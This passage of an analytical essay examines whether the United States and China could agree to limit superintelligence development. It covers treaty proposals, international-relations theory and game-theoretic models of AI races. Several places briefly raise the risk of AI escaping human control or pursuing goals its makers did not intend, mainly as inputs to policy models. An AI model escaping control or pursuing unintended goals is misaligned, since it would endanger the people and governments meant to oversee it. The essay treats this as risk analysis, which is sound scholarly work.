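Most of the detail in both proposals concerns cheating. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that institutionalists had solved only this half of the problem. A state may still reject a deal that it knows both sides would keep, because the other side would gain more and could later become an enemy. Grieco thought states care less about relative gains when dealing with allies, and more when their own power is declining or the subject is military. An American president negotiating with China over AI would have most of these reasons to care a great deal about relative gains.

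Mearsheimer argues that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. On this view, the balance between the superpowers kept Europe stable during the Cold War, and NATO was a product of that balance.

In *AI 2040*, the solution to cheating makes the problem of relative gains worse. Vaynman and Volpe thought inspection of AI would fail because it would expose too many secrets. The scenario avoids this by having companies publish their research, which leaves inspectors with less to expose. But American companies have better research, so publishing it gives away much of their lead.

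Friedman uses this to argue that a shared danger does not by itself produce a deal both sides would keep. Beijing would like a deal that gave it American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, but these are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that protected a decisive American lead as containment. There may be no terms that both governments prefer to having no deal, and inspections would not change that.

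Friedman also doubts that the verification could work without trust, since each side would have to believe the other's first declaration of its chips and trust the monitoring equipment. Friedman reports that the group itself says core parts of this work have not started or are behind schedule, yet in the scenario nearly all the world's AI computing power is monitored within about three years. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, all important to the chip supply, would demand something in return for taking part. The president would also need the cooperation of Congress, the courts and private companies.

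Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators approve of it and American regulators want it banned, so the two presidents shout and threaten until Xi Jinping gives in. The critique points out that states usually sign agreements to avoid settling matters by raw power, and that few would let a rival cripple their economy without knowing what steps would come first.

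Koremenos found in a 2007 study that only about half of international agreements contain provisions for settling disputes. But she found such provisions more often where states had strong incentives to cheat or faced great uncertainty, as they would in any deal on superintelligence.

### What the defenders answer

Keohane and Lisa Martin replied to Mearsheimer in 1995 that institutions can also reduce worries about relative gains by showing each state what the others are getting and helping to even out the gains over time. This is a good answer if the gains can be divided, but a lead in superintelligence might be too valuable to trade for anything else.

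Kokotajlo tries to show that Washington has less to lose than Friedman supposes. In the 80,000 Hours interview he gives three reasons for Americans to want the deal, any one of which he thinks could be enough: they might lose control of the AI, a company chief or a president might use it to become a dictator, or frightened rivals might start a world war. The second reason challenges Grieco's framing of the problem, because most Americans could lose even if the United States won.

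Kokotajlo is more cautious about China. He thinks its leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. He thinks they would be unlikely to sign while they held both views. They might change their minds if they saw more accidents or realised that the American advantage in computing power would keep them behind. He still thinks the United States is more likely to refuse, because it is ahead.

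One of the scenario's authors similarly argues in a reply to *Is it Actually a Deal?* that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want an agreement. This explains why one side would sign, but it supports Friedman's argument that the other would not. If Beijing wants a deal because it is losing, Washington has less reason to offer one, and the positions reverse if China catches up. An agreement is most likely when neither government is confident of winning, or when both fear the technology itself. In *AI 2040*, the United States has a clear lead in 2029, and its leaders are unusually wise by what Astral Codex Ten calls "narrative fiat". The scenario can therefore show what would follow from American consent, but not that consent is likely.

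The same author replies that the procedure is missing because the group chose to leave the rules loose, and that even a deal governments work out as they go would be better than the present race. That may be true, but it does not explain why governments would sign.

Issue linkage might help more. The rational design literature suggests that states use it to overcome disputes about who gains most, but Kokotajlo says his group has no strong opinion about which concessions each side should make. Friedman mentions one possibility, a conditional relaxation of American export controls on chips. Kokotajlo suspects that those controls have made a deal less likely, partly because smuggling means that even the Chinese government may not know where all its chips are. If it doesn't know, it can't prove that it is being honest about them.

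Friedman would begin with hotlines, notifications and limited inspections of civilian data centres, with Plan A as a distant possible end point. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with measures to increase confidence and transparency. Scenario writers could place these early stages between managed rivalry and a binding treaty on the coordination axis. These stages would let each government see how well the other complied before either had risked much.

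### What the nuclear analogy can teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency is a poor precedent for binding great powers, though people who want an international agency for AI often point to it. Its inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, keep their weapons and choose which civilian sites to open to inspection. The agency reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the same five countries have vetoes.

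Arms control between Washington and Moscow is a closer match, and Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two superpowers destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Rivals have thus accepted intrusive checks on weapons that mattered to them. They have also set up standing bodies to deal with complaints, such as the Standing Consultative Commission of 1972. A similar body could fill the gap in the deal that *AI 2040* proposes.

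Such agreements have a mixed record of lasting. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 during the war in Ukraine and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Institutionalists can point out that the first START treaty survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of its two signatories. Realists can reply that the limits failed once relations became bad enough.

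The nuclear analogy is weakest where *AI 2040* relies on mutual destruction. As *Is it Actually a Deal?* observes, radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts who disagree to tell them that a dangerous AI project was under way. The data centres in *AI 2040* are also deliberately vulnerable, unlike missiles built to survive a first strike. Friedman warns that in a crisis a government might seize or destroy them early for fear of losing its chance.

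Kokotajlo sees another difference, which favours a deal. A nuclear arsenal is unlikely to turn on its owner or make a president into a dictator, but superintelligence might do either, so its owner has more reason for restraint. He prefers to compare Plan A with the alliance against Hitler, during which American and Soviet officials were in constant contact even though Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the American atomic bomb project. That alliance shows how quickly enemies can start to cooperate. But Plan A would have to last a decade, and the alliance broke down within a few years of Germany's defeat, which suggests that the common enemy had held it together.

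### The belief behind each treaty

*AI 2040* depends on American leaders accepting near-equality with China in exchange for more time. They could accept it for any of Kokotajlo's three reasons, so they would not have to believe that superintelligence is likely to escape control. If they valued their lead more than the extra time, they would refuse the deal even if inspectors could find every chip in the world.

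MIRI's draft treaty depends on leaders in both countries believing that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. Leaders who believed this would care much less about relative gains, because building it first would bring no advantage, and they would have little reason to cheat. But if one government came to think it could control the technology, complying with the treaty would mean giving up the greatest advantage any state had ever had, and its rival would know that. The belief would have to persist through changes of leadership for as long as the halt lasted.

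Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes two prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, who have warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence. Their warnings show that the idea has respectable supporters in China, but the country's leaders would have to sign any agreement.

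## Would an American lead bring order or conflict?

*AI 2040* and MIRI's draft treaty would both require the United States to give up some of its lead in AI. Other authors want it to extend that lead, because they expect a clear American advantage to make the world safer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, describes a good future in which American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese AI, and a bad one in which the two countries are nearly level. But Hendrycks and colleagues think a bid for monopoly would provoke an attack.

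The hope that an American lead in AI would bring order draws on hegemonic stability theory, while the fear that it would bring conflict draws on power transition theory. Both depend on the assumption that the lead would turn into dominance over other states.

### One state to keep order

Hegemonic stability theory is the claim that an open, orderly international system needs one dominant state to uphold it. The economist Charles Kindleberger supplied the basic idea in *The World in Depression* (1973), where he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country acted as a stabiliser. Britain had done so before 1914 but no longer could, while the United States was able but unwilling. A stabiliser keeps its market open to goods that nobody else will buy, lends abroad when other lenders pull back, and supplies cash in a panic. Every country benefits whether or not it helps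 to pay, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. Only a very large country gains enough to bear the cost alone.

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) gives a harsher account, in which the dominant state makes rules mainly for its own benefit and enforces them by its strength. The order lasts until other states outgrow the dominant one, and then a great war usually determines who makes the next rules.

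Keohane, who gave the theory its name, denied that dominance was either necessary for cooperation or enough to produce it. Kindleberger's own example shows that it is not enough, since the United States already had the strongest economy in the 1930s and did not lead. Duncan Snidal argued in 1985 that a small group of large states could keep order together. If so, the United States and China could together stop dangerous AI from spreading, without either having to dominate the other. The theory also rests on few cases, mainly Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945.

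Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied similar reasoning to AI in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought no treaty signed before superintelligence arrived would hold, because a country that secretly built it could overpower everyone else. Cheating on Cold War arms control offered much less, since each superpower still had thousands of warheads and gained little from building a few more.

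Aschenbrenner wanted a coalition of democracies, led by the United States, to get about two years ahead. The coalition could then spend part of its lead on safety. For example, it could pause for six months at a critical moment, which a country with a two-month lead could not risk. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China a deal. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the technology's spread. Aschenbrenner modeled this on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he thought American military power ultimately upheld.

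This is closer to Gilpin's order than to Kindleberger's, because China would agree only after it had lost. Anthropic makes a milder case, expecting talks with China on AI safety to go best when the United States is well ahead, but rejecting the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because it competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips and American models it wants to restrict.

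### Rising and falling powers

Power transition theory is the claim that war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising state nears parity with the dominant one. A.F.K. Organski proposed it in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980). Their followers count two states as near parity once the challenger has 80% of the dominant state's power. Parity alone is not supposed to cause war. The American economy overtook the British one between 1875 and 1880 without a war, which power transition theorists explain by saying that the United States was content with the order Britain had built.

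In *Roundtable XII-2*, DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) debate a book by the political scientist Steve Chan that attacks the theory. One contributor, Jack Levy, notes that the theory's supporters have never settled who starts the war, or when. Organski expected the challenger to attack before it had caught up, although it would probably lose and would do better to wait. He and Kugler later concluded that it attacks after overtaking. Levy also describes preventive war, in which a declining state attacks while it still has a good chance of winning. He thinks this fits 1914 better than a German challenge to Britain, because Germany mainly feared Russia's growing power.

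National power is also hard to measure. One index that researchers have often used puts China ahead of the United States as early as the late 1990s. J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory in the same debate, accepts that such measures have misled people, but replies that the theory concerns probabilities and that tests consistently find war more likely near parity. He also concedes that transitions between the very strongest states are too rare for firm statistical conclusions.

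Graham Allison of Harvard made a simpler version famous as "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 rivalries between a rising and a ruling power across 500 years, and 12 of them ended in war.

Critics dispute both the list and what it can prove. Levy objects that Allison treats the First World War as a struggle between Britain and Germany, although their naval race was basically over by 1912. Others complain that the list mixes contests for regional dominance with contests for global dominance. Hanania's *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* quotes Allison himself agreeing that 16 cases are too few to support general laws. Some of the peaceful cases are also hard to apply today. Spain and Portugal avoided war in 1494 partly because both crowns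 feared excommunication by the pope, and nobody has comparable authority over Washington and Beijing. Both rivalries on the list from after 1945 stayed peaceful, so the figure of 12 wars in 16 cases is a poor guide to how nuclear powers behave.

A sudden lead in AI would change the parity condition in a way that Organski did not consider. Suppose China has 85% of American power, just inside the range that the theory treats as dangerous. If AI increased American power by 50% while China's stayed the same, China would drop to 57%. Taken literally, the theory implies that this lead would make war less likely. If China got the same boost instead, it would rise to about 128% of American power and could skip most of the slow approach to parity that the theory describes.

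The danger would come before the United States had established its lead, when Beijing saw that it was about to fall behind. In Organski's power transition theory, challengers grow over decades, so they can usually expect to be stronger if they wait. AI could reverse that expectation within a year or two, and China would then have a declining state's motive for preventive war.

An American promise of good behaviour might not remove rivals' motive to attack early. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that a state about to become much stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal has this weakness, since nothing would hold the United States to its promise of non-interference once it had won. He did expect "tremendous" incentives for first strikes at the start, because rivals would have only a short time to disable the leader's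 computing centres.

### From a lead to dominance

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the "dominance doctrine", the belief that a lead in AI becomes dominance. According to this doctrine, AI takes over AI research, so the leading country improves its AI faster than its rivals and keeps extending its lead. It uses its systems to invent weapons and automate factories. Eventually it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and permanently stop their AI programmes. Each step also assumes that the winner can control its own superintelligence.

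Aschenbrenner's evidence for the military step was the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, whose army was the fourth largest in the world. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argued that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. However, China has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have.

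### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues explains why that difference would persist after AGI. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and America's thousands of extra warheads do not change this. Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. AI could make the United States much stronger in a conventional war, but in a nuclear crisis over the survival of the Chinese government, Beijing would still accept more risk than Washington.

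To escape this, the leading country would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or block every one that was launched. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand, and no AI could reliably estimate the chance of success without data from real attempts. The defender could also add decoys or keep missile submarines in an inland lake. A perfect defence would have to stop missiles that change course at random and bombs that agents had already smuggled in.

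Aschenbrenner imagined technologies that could defeat a nuclear deterrent, including sensors that could find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that could sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Any of these might be feasible, but his argument holds only if they work almost perfectly the first time. If China had 600 warheads, a strike that destroyed 99% of them would leave six. Fearon's argument requires only enough doubt about success to deter an attacker.

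Fearon's argument applies only to the vital interests of nuclear-armed states. He accepts that AI could help a country seize or hold territory that matters less to its opponent, and his example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces nearby. A country with a long lead might therefore dominate states without nuclear weapons even if it could never invade its main rival. Countermeasures also take time to build, and Fearon warns that trying to restore a threatened deterrent could create new dangers.

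### From invention to national power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also denies that AGI would automatically bring dominance. A government would have to find valuable tasks for it that other methods could not do more cheaply, and sometimes this might not work. Stokes identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

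- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people see around the world
- new military capabilities
- loss of control over AI, or AI that pursues the wrong goals on a large scale
- the political effects that follow from all this

A lead in AI could reduce a country's power as well as increase it. The leading country might be the first to lose control of its AI systems, and rapid job losses might make a country harder to govern.

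Stokes also divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. The motive for preventive war would be strongest in the second phase. The order that Aschenbrenner hoped for would come in the third, if the United States were the country with AGI. But the phases could be hard to distinguish if nobody could tell when AGI had arrived. Beijing might then miss its chance to strike, or strike at a project that was years from success.

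Two of the report's recommendations fit different beliefs about how much a lead matters. The report advises the United States to run an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which makes most sense if a Chinese lead would be disastrous. It also advises preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the United States could recover from losing the lead.

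Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters so much. *Who will win the AI race?* (Good Authority, 2025) describes his argument that national power depends less on breakthrough inventions than on how widely a country spreads new technology through its economy. Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which raise productivity in many industries but can take decades to do so. Many historians of great powers look instead for the state that dominated the newest industry and profited from its monopoly. Ding's book *Technology and the rise of great powers* draws its evidence from three industrial revolutions, according to Meacci's review of the same title (2025).

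Ding uses Japan to warn against judging a country by its best companies. In an interview with EIG (2024), an American economic research group, he says that Japanese productivity rose from about 30% of the American level to within 5% of it. Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but other sectors, such as services, did much worse. Japan never replaced the United States as the leading economic power.

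Ding thinks the United States is better than China at spreading new technology, according to The Wire China. Anthropic also thinks adoption matters, but its bad scenario assumes China would be better at it. Chinese models in that scenario are slightly weaker than American ones, but the government gets businesses and the armed forces to adopt them faster, and the balance of power shifts towards China. A few historical cases support Ding, but in all of them people had to learn to use the new machines. An AI system that could install itself and retrain the staff might spread much faster.

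### When a lead is large enough

A big enough lead could overcome these limits. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models the gaps between two competing economies in AI quality, AI use, and hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use teaches developers how to improve the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. If copying and slow investment outweigh these effects, the follower catches up. Otherwise, even a modest lead can grow until the follower cannot close it.

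This can happen without an intelligence explosion, because using AI and reinvesting the profits can widen the gap on their own. Ding could therefore be right about diffusion but wrong to find it reassuring, since the country that spreads AI best may pull away for good. Sytsma's simulations produced both catching up and runaway dominance, depending on the values he chose for quantities that are still unknown. He also assumed that AGI could perfectly replace human workers and that its owners would keep control of it, both of which favour the leader.

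An overwhelming economic lead would weaken Fearon's argument too. A country that produced many times more than its rival might build sensors and interceptors faster than the rival could build decoys. But it would still have to trust an untested attack and find any bombs already hidden in its cities. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders. He adds that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to immediately try to destroy all work on it, by force if necessary. Racing for such powers would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

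### The same lead at both ends of the axis

Suppose the United States has an 18-month lead in every scenario, and only the effect of that lead changes.

| What the lead gives the United States | What Beijing can do | Place on the coordination axis |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI but little extra power | Wait, copy and compete | Managed rivalry, with time to negotiate a treaty |
| Much greater wealth, but no way to disarm China | Rely on its nuclear weapons and bargain from a weaker position | Managed rivalry, with more deals on American terms |
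| Dominance that Beijing sees coming | Attack or sabotage before it is too late | Open conflict |
| Dominance that arrives before Beijing can react | Accept American terms | Limits and inspections that resemble a binding treaty |

The arrangement in the last row is hard to place on the axis, because putting it at the cooperative end would count China's obedience as coordination. It could have the same inspectors and limits as a treaty between equals, but China would not have chosen it and would have every reason to escape if China recovered its strength.

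An author who presents an American lead as the safe branch also has to explain how the world gets past the third row. The lead must become large enough to leave Beijing no choice before Beijing can do anything about it. Aschenbrenner proposed making China an offer only once an American victory was clear, which would be after the months when Beijing had the most reason to attack.

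## What formal models of an AI race assume

A government that sees its rival about to pull ahead in AI has to weigh the value of winning against the chance of disaster and guess what the rival will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, represents each of these as a number. In a model, the payoffs and rules express the author's beliefs about world politics, and readers can change a payoff or rule to see whether the conclusion still holds.

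### A race between two states

Suppose two states each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back on superintelligence or race for it. The payoffs are invented and measure how much a state values each outcome. If both hold back, each gets 60 from slower progress. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of getting 100, for an expected payoff of 50. If at least one state races, there is also a probability q of a catastrophe that reduces each state's payoff by 200.

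| A state's own payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 60 | 0 − 200q |
| **It races** | 100 − 200q | 50 − 200q |

If the rival holds back, a state gets 60 by holding back too and 100 − 200q by racing, so holding back is the best reply only when q is at least 0.2. Below that, the game is the prisoner's dilemma that Keohane used, and each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Above 0.2, it is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Each state then prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it fears that the other will race.

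Mutual racing remains stable in the stag hunt. If the rival races, the risk of catastrophe is the same whatever a state does, so it compares a payoff of 50 for racing with 0 for holding back, and races too. But greater danger means a state needs less trust in its rival to hold back. At q = 0.3, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 71% likely to do so, and at q = 0.5, if it thinks this is at least about 45% likely.

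An author who assumes a one-off prisoner's dilemma will leave mutual restraint off the coordination axis, while one who assumes a stag hunt will include both restraint and racing, even if they agree about everything except the size of q.

### Adding relative gains

A model can include the realists' concern about relative gains by subtracting k times the rival's payoff from each state's own. At k = 0, a state ignores its rival's payoff, and at k = 1, it cares only about the difference between the two payoffs.

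At k = 0.5, mutual restraint is worth 60 minus half of the rival's 60, or 30. A lone racer still gets 100, since the rival gets nothing. But the catastrophe now lowers the racer's payoff by only 100, because half of the rival's loss counts as a gain. Holding back is therefore the best reply only if 30 is at least 100 − 100q, which requires q to be at least 0.7. Above about k = 0.62, racing is the better reply even if catastrophe is certain.

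This result depends on the assumption that a state counts its rival's destruction as compensation for its own. If states compared only their ordinary gains and counted a shared catastrophe as a full loss, the threshold would be 0.35 at k = 0.5 and only 0.5 even at k = 1. This alternative fits Mearsheimer's theory better, because his states want above all to survive. A realist can therefore believe that states care about relative gains and still think that enough danger would make restraint worthwhile.

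*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a similar formula, in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. The paper concludes that rivalry drives both sides to cut safety work to the minimum. But the formula implies the same cuts even without a rival. Safety work slows a state's own progress, which lowers its security even if the coefficient is zero, and the formula has no term for the harm from a catastrophe.

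### Adding repetition

A repeated version of the game, with q = 0.1, can test Keohane's argument about repeated dealings. Each state holds back until the other races, then races forever. This version treats a catastrophe as a setback that both states survive. A state that cheats in the first round gets 80 instead of 60 in that round, then 30 instead of 60 in every later round. Cooperation requires a discount factor, the value a state places today on a payoff of 1 in the next round, of at least 0.4.

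If k = 0.5, a state that cheats gains 60 at once and loses 15 in each later round, so the discount factor must be at least 0.8 to sustain cooperation. Keohane's argument still holds for states that care about relative gains, but they have to be much more patient.

Repeated play does not sustain restraint if the first state to win leaves its rival unable to respond. Suppose a state races alone, builds superintelligence, and collects 80 in every later round. Cheating then brings 80 a round instead of 60, so no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile. This assumes that the prize lasts. If the winner got 80 once and nothing afterwards, any state with a discount factor above 0.25 would rather keep collecting 60 a round.

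The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a repeated game with an uncertain end. In each round, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. If AGI arrives, the game ends. If it doesn't, both countries benefit from the AI they already have. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, if reaching it first is not worth much more than reaching it second, and if keeping to the baseline pace yields more in the meantime than accelerating alone.

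One formal model of an AI race multiplies the net gain from sprinting to AGI by p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. If p rises from 10% to 50%, that multiplier becomes nine times as large. Two governments might therefore cooperate while AGI seems distant and stop as it gets closer, even though neither has changed its aims.

### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

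Abraham and colleagues also analyse a one-off version, which produces the same two games as the worked example. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 points, coming second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from a half to three quarters. Accelerating is then worth a quarter of the 80-point difference, or 20 points. If the shared loss from risky development is below 20 points, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if it is above 20, mutual restraint becomes stable.

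Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, two states are about to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes almost the whole prize. If the AGI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, both states suffer the same catastrophic loss. Each state deploys once leading is better than following. Because the loss is the same for both, it cancels out of this comparison, so a greater catastrophe does not delay deployment. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

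The papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when a state waits. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries choose at the start and can avoid the disaster if both hold back. Tan starts with the race under way and assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy at that moment with the same risk. This is the right-hand column of the worked game, where both cells contain 200q. Tan's reasoning holds for a state that is sure its rival will race, but the model gives no evidence that the rival will. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the belief that the rival will race among the assumptions that the case for racing depends on.

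Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. A more destructive war then makes a first strike less attractive, because the strike would cause the destruction.

Tan's conclusion becomes bleaker if each government thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. The worse the potential catastrophe, the more reason both have to deploy first, since each thinks it is protecting the world from the other's less safe AI. Sharing the gains has the opposite effect, because as the follower's share approaches half, the AGI has to be worth more and more before either government rushes to deploy it. This supports the institutionalists' argument that evening out gains can make cooperation possible.

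In Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle, so the leader can limit it by pausing, even while the other firm races to catch up. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At moderate risk both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk only restraint is. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before the other responds. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

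### A pause that still has a winner

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest alone could lead two states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each state chooses once between racing and pausing. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if the winner paused.

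The outcome of the race depends on the frontrunner's lead, the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, and technological uncertainty. The harm is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

Different values produce four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, they may both race or both pause. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it.

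For two equally capable states, the formulas that Roussel and colleagues derive give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Preemption if a catastrophe costs less than | Safe Harmony if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 safe wins | 8.9 safe wins |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 safe wins | 5.9 safe wins |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 safe wins | 2.2 safe wins |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in the Trust world. The results change if one state has a clear lead. Suppose the values are those in the first row, except that the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The frontrunner then pauses whatever the laggard does, once a catastrophe would be more than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard keeps racing against a paused frontrunner until that ratio reaches about 3.6.

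In Safe Harmony, unlike in the worked game, each state pauses even if it expects the other to race. This is possible because a state that pauses can still win, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. With the values in the first row, a pausing state has an 18% chance of beating an equally capable rival that races. In the worked game, holding back cannot prevent the disaster that a racing rival might cause.

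In these formulas, one state always ends up with superintelligence, even if both pause. The "moratorium" is therefore closer to a slow, perfectly safe race than to the halt in MIRI's draft treaty. Technological uncertainty only makes the winner harder to predict in the formulas, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

Roussel and colleagues think states increasingly fear a catastrophe, citing open letters, American opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but they do not show how governments weigh a catastrophe against winning the race, and little of the evidence concerns China's leaders.

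### From the case for racing to the case for restraint

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts the premises of people who want the United States to race and argues that these premises support cooperation. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that governments know this, and that states act rationally to survive. The last assumption is defensive realism, which is closer to Waltz than to Mearsheimer because it does not assume that states want dominance.

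They argue that racing for a weapon this powerful would create the same dangers Kokotajlo names: an attack by frightened rivals, loss of control, and a seizure of power at home by whoever ran the project.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other state 0. (Their printed table appears to reverse the last two figures, but their explanation requires this order.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do so. They conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

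That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers 10 and 2. In the worked game at q = 0.3, which is also a stag hunt, a state needs to be 71% confident. If a government valued sole possession of superintelligence at 11 instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. A realist like Mearsheimer could well choose such a number.

Katzke and Futerman show how a defensive state could rationally race. Suppose Washington thinks its own project has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building superintelligence if Washington holds back. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build, because 10% is the smaller risk. A treaty that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to 5% would reverse the decision, even if Washington's fears and aims stayed the same.

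### Models that start without cooperation

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so the stable outcome is mutual sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped the threat of sabotage would keep both sides cautious, but in Root's game both countries carry it out.

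Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes the competition worse. Repeated play usually makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma, but the worked game shows that it does not if one victory is final. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers shared by both countries that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to others. As in the worked game, a large enough shared danger can outweigh the temptation to cheat.

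*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues in words and assigns no payoffs. It assumes that no international agreement stops the development of dangerous AI. Like the dominance doctrine, it assumes that once AI automates most AI research, a lead can only grow, because everything else that matters strategically then depends on how good a country's best AI is at improving AI. These assumptions leave three outcomes: one superpower dominates the world permanently, a superpower that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader, or AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.

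This list leaves out cooperation because the paper assumes there will be none, so the list is not evidence that cooperation is unlikely. It leaves out lasting competition because of the second premise, that a lead in AI keeps growing. According to the paper, future trajectories are much harder to predict if AI progress levels off before AI can automate research. A follow-up, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, drops the first premise and describes how less powerful countries could form a binding agreement without the superpowers' initial cooperation.

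In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find restraint easier when they can see each other's progress. The same premise reverses this effect in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, where a clear view of the leader's progress makes war more likely. Scenario writers who include inspectors need to decide whether a government that learns it is losing has any option besides attacking.

### Numbers nobody has measured

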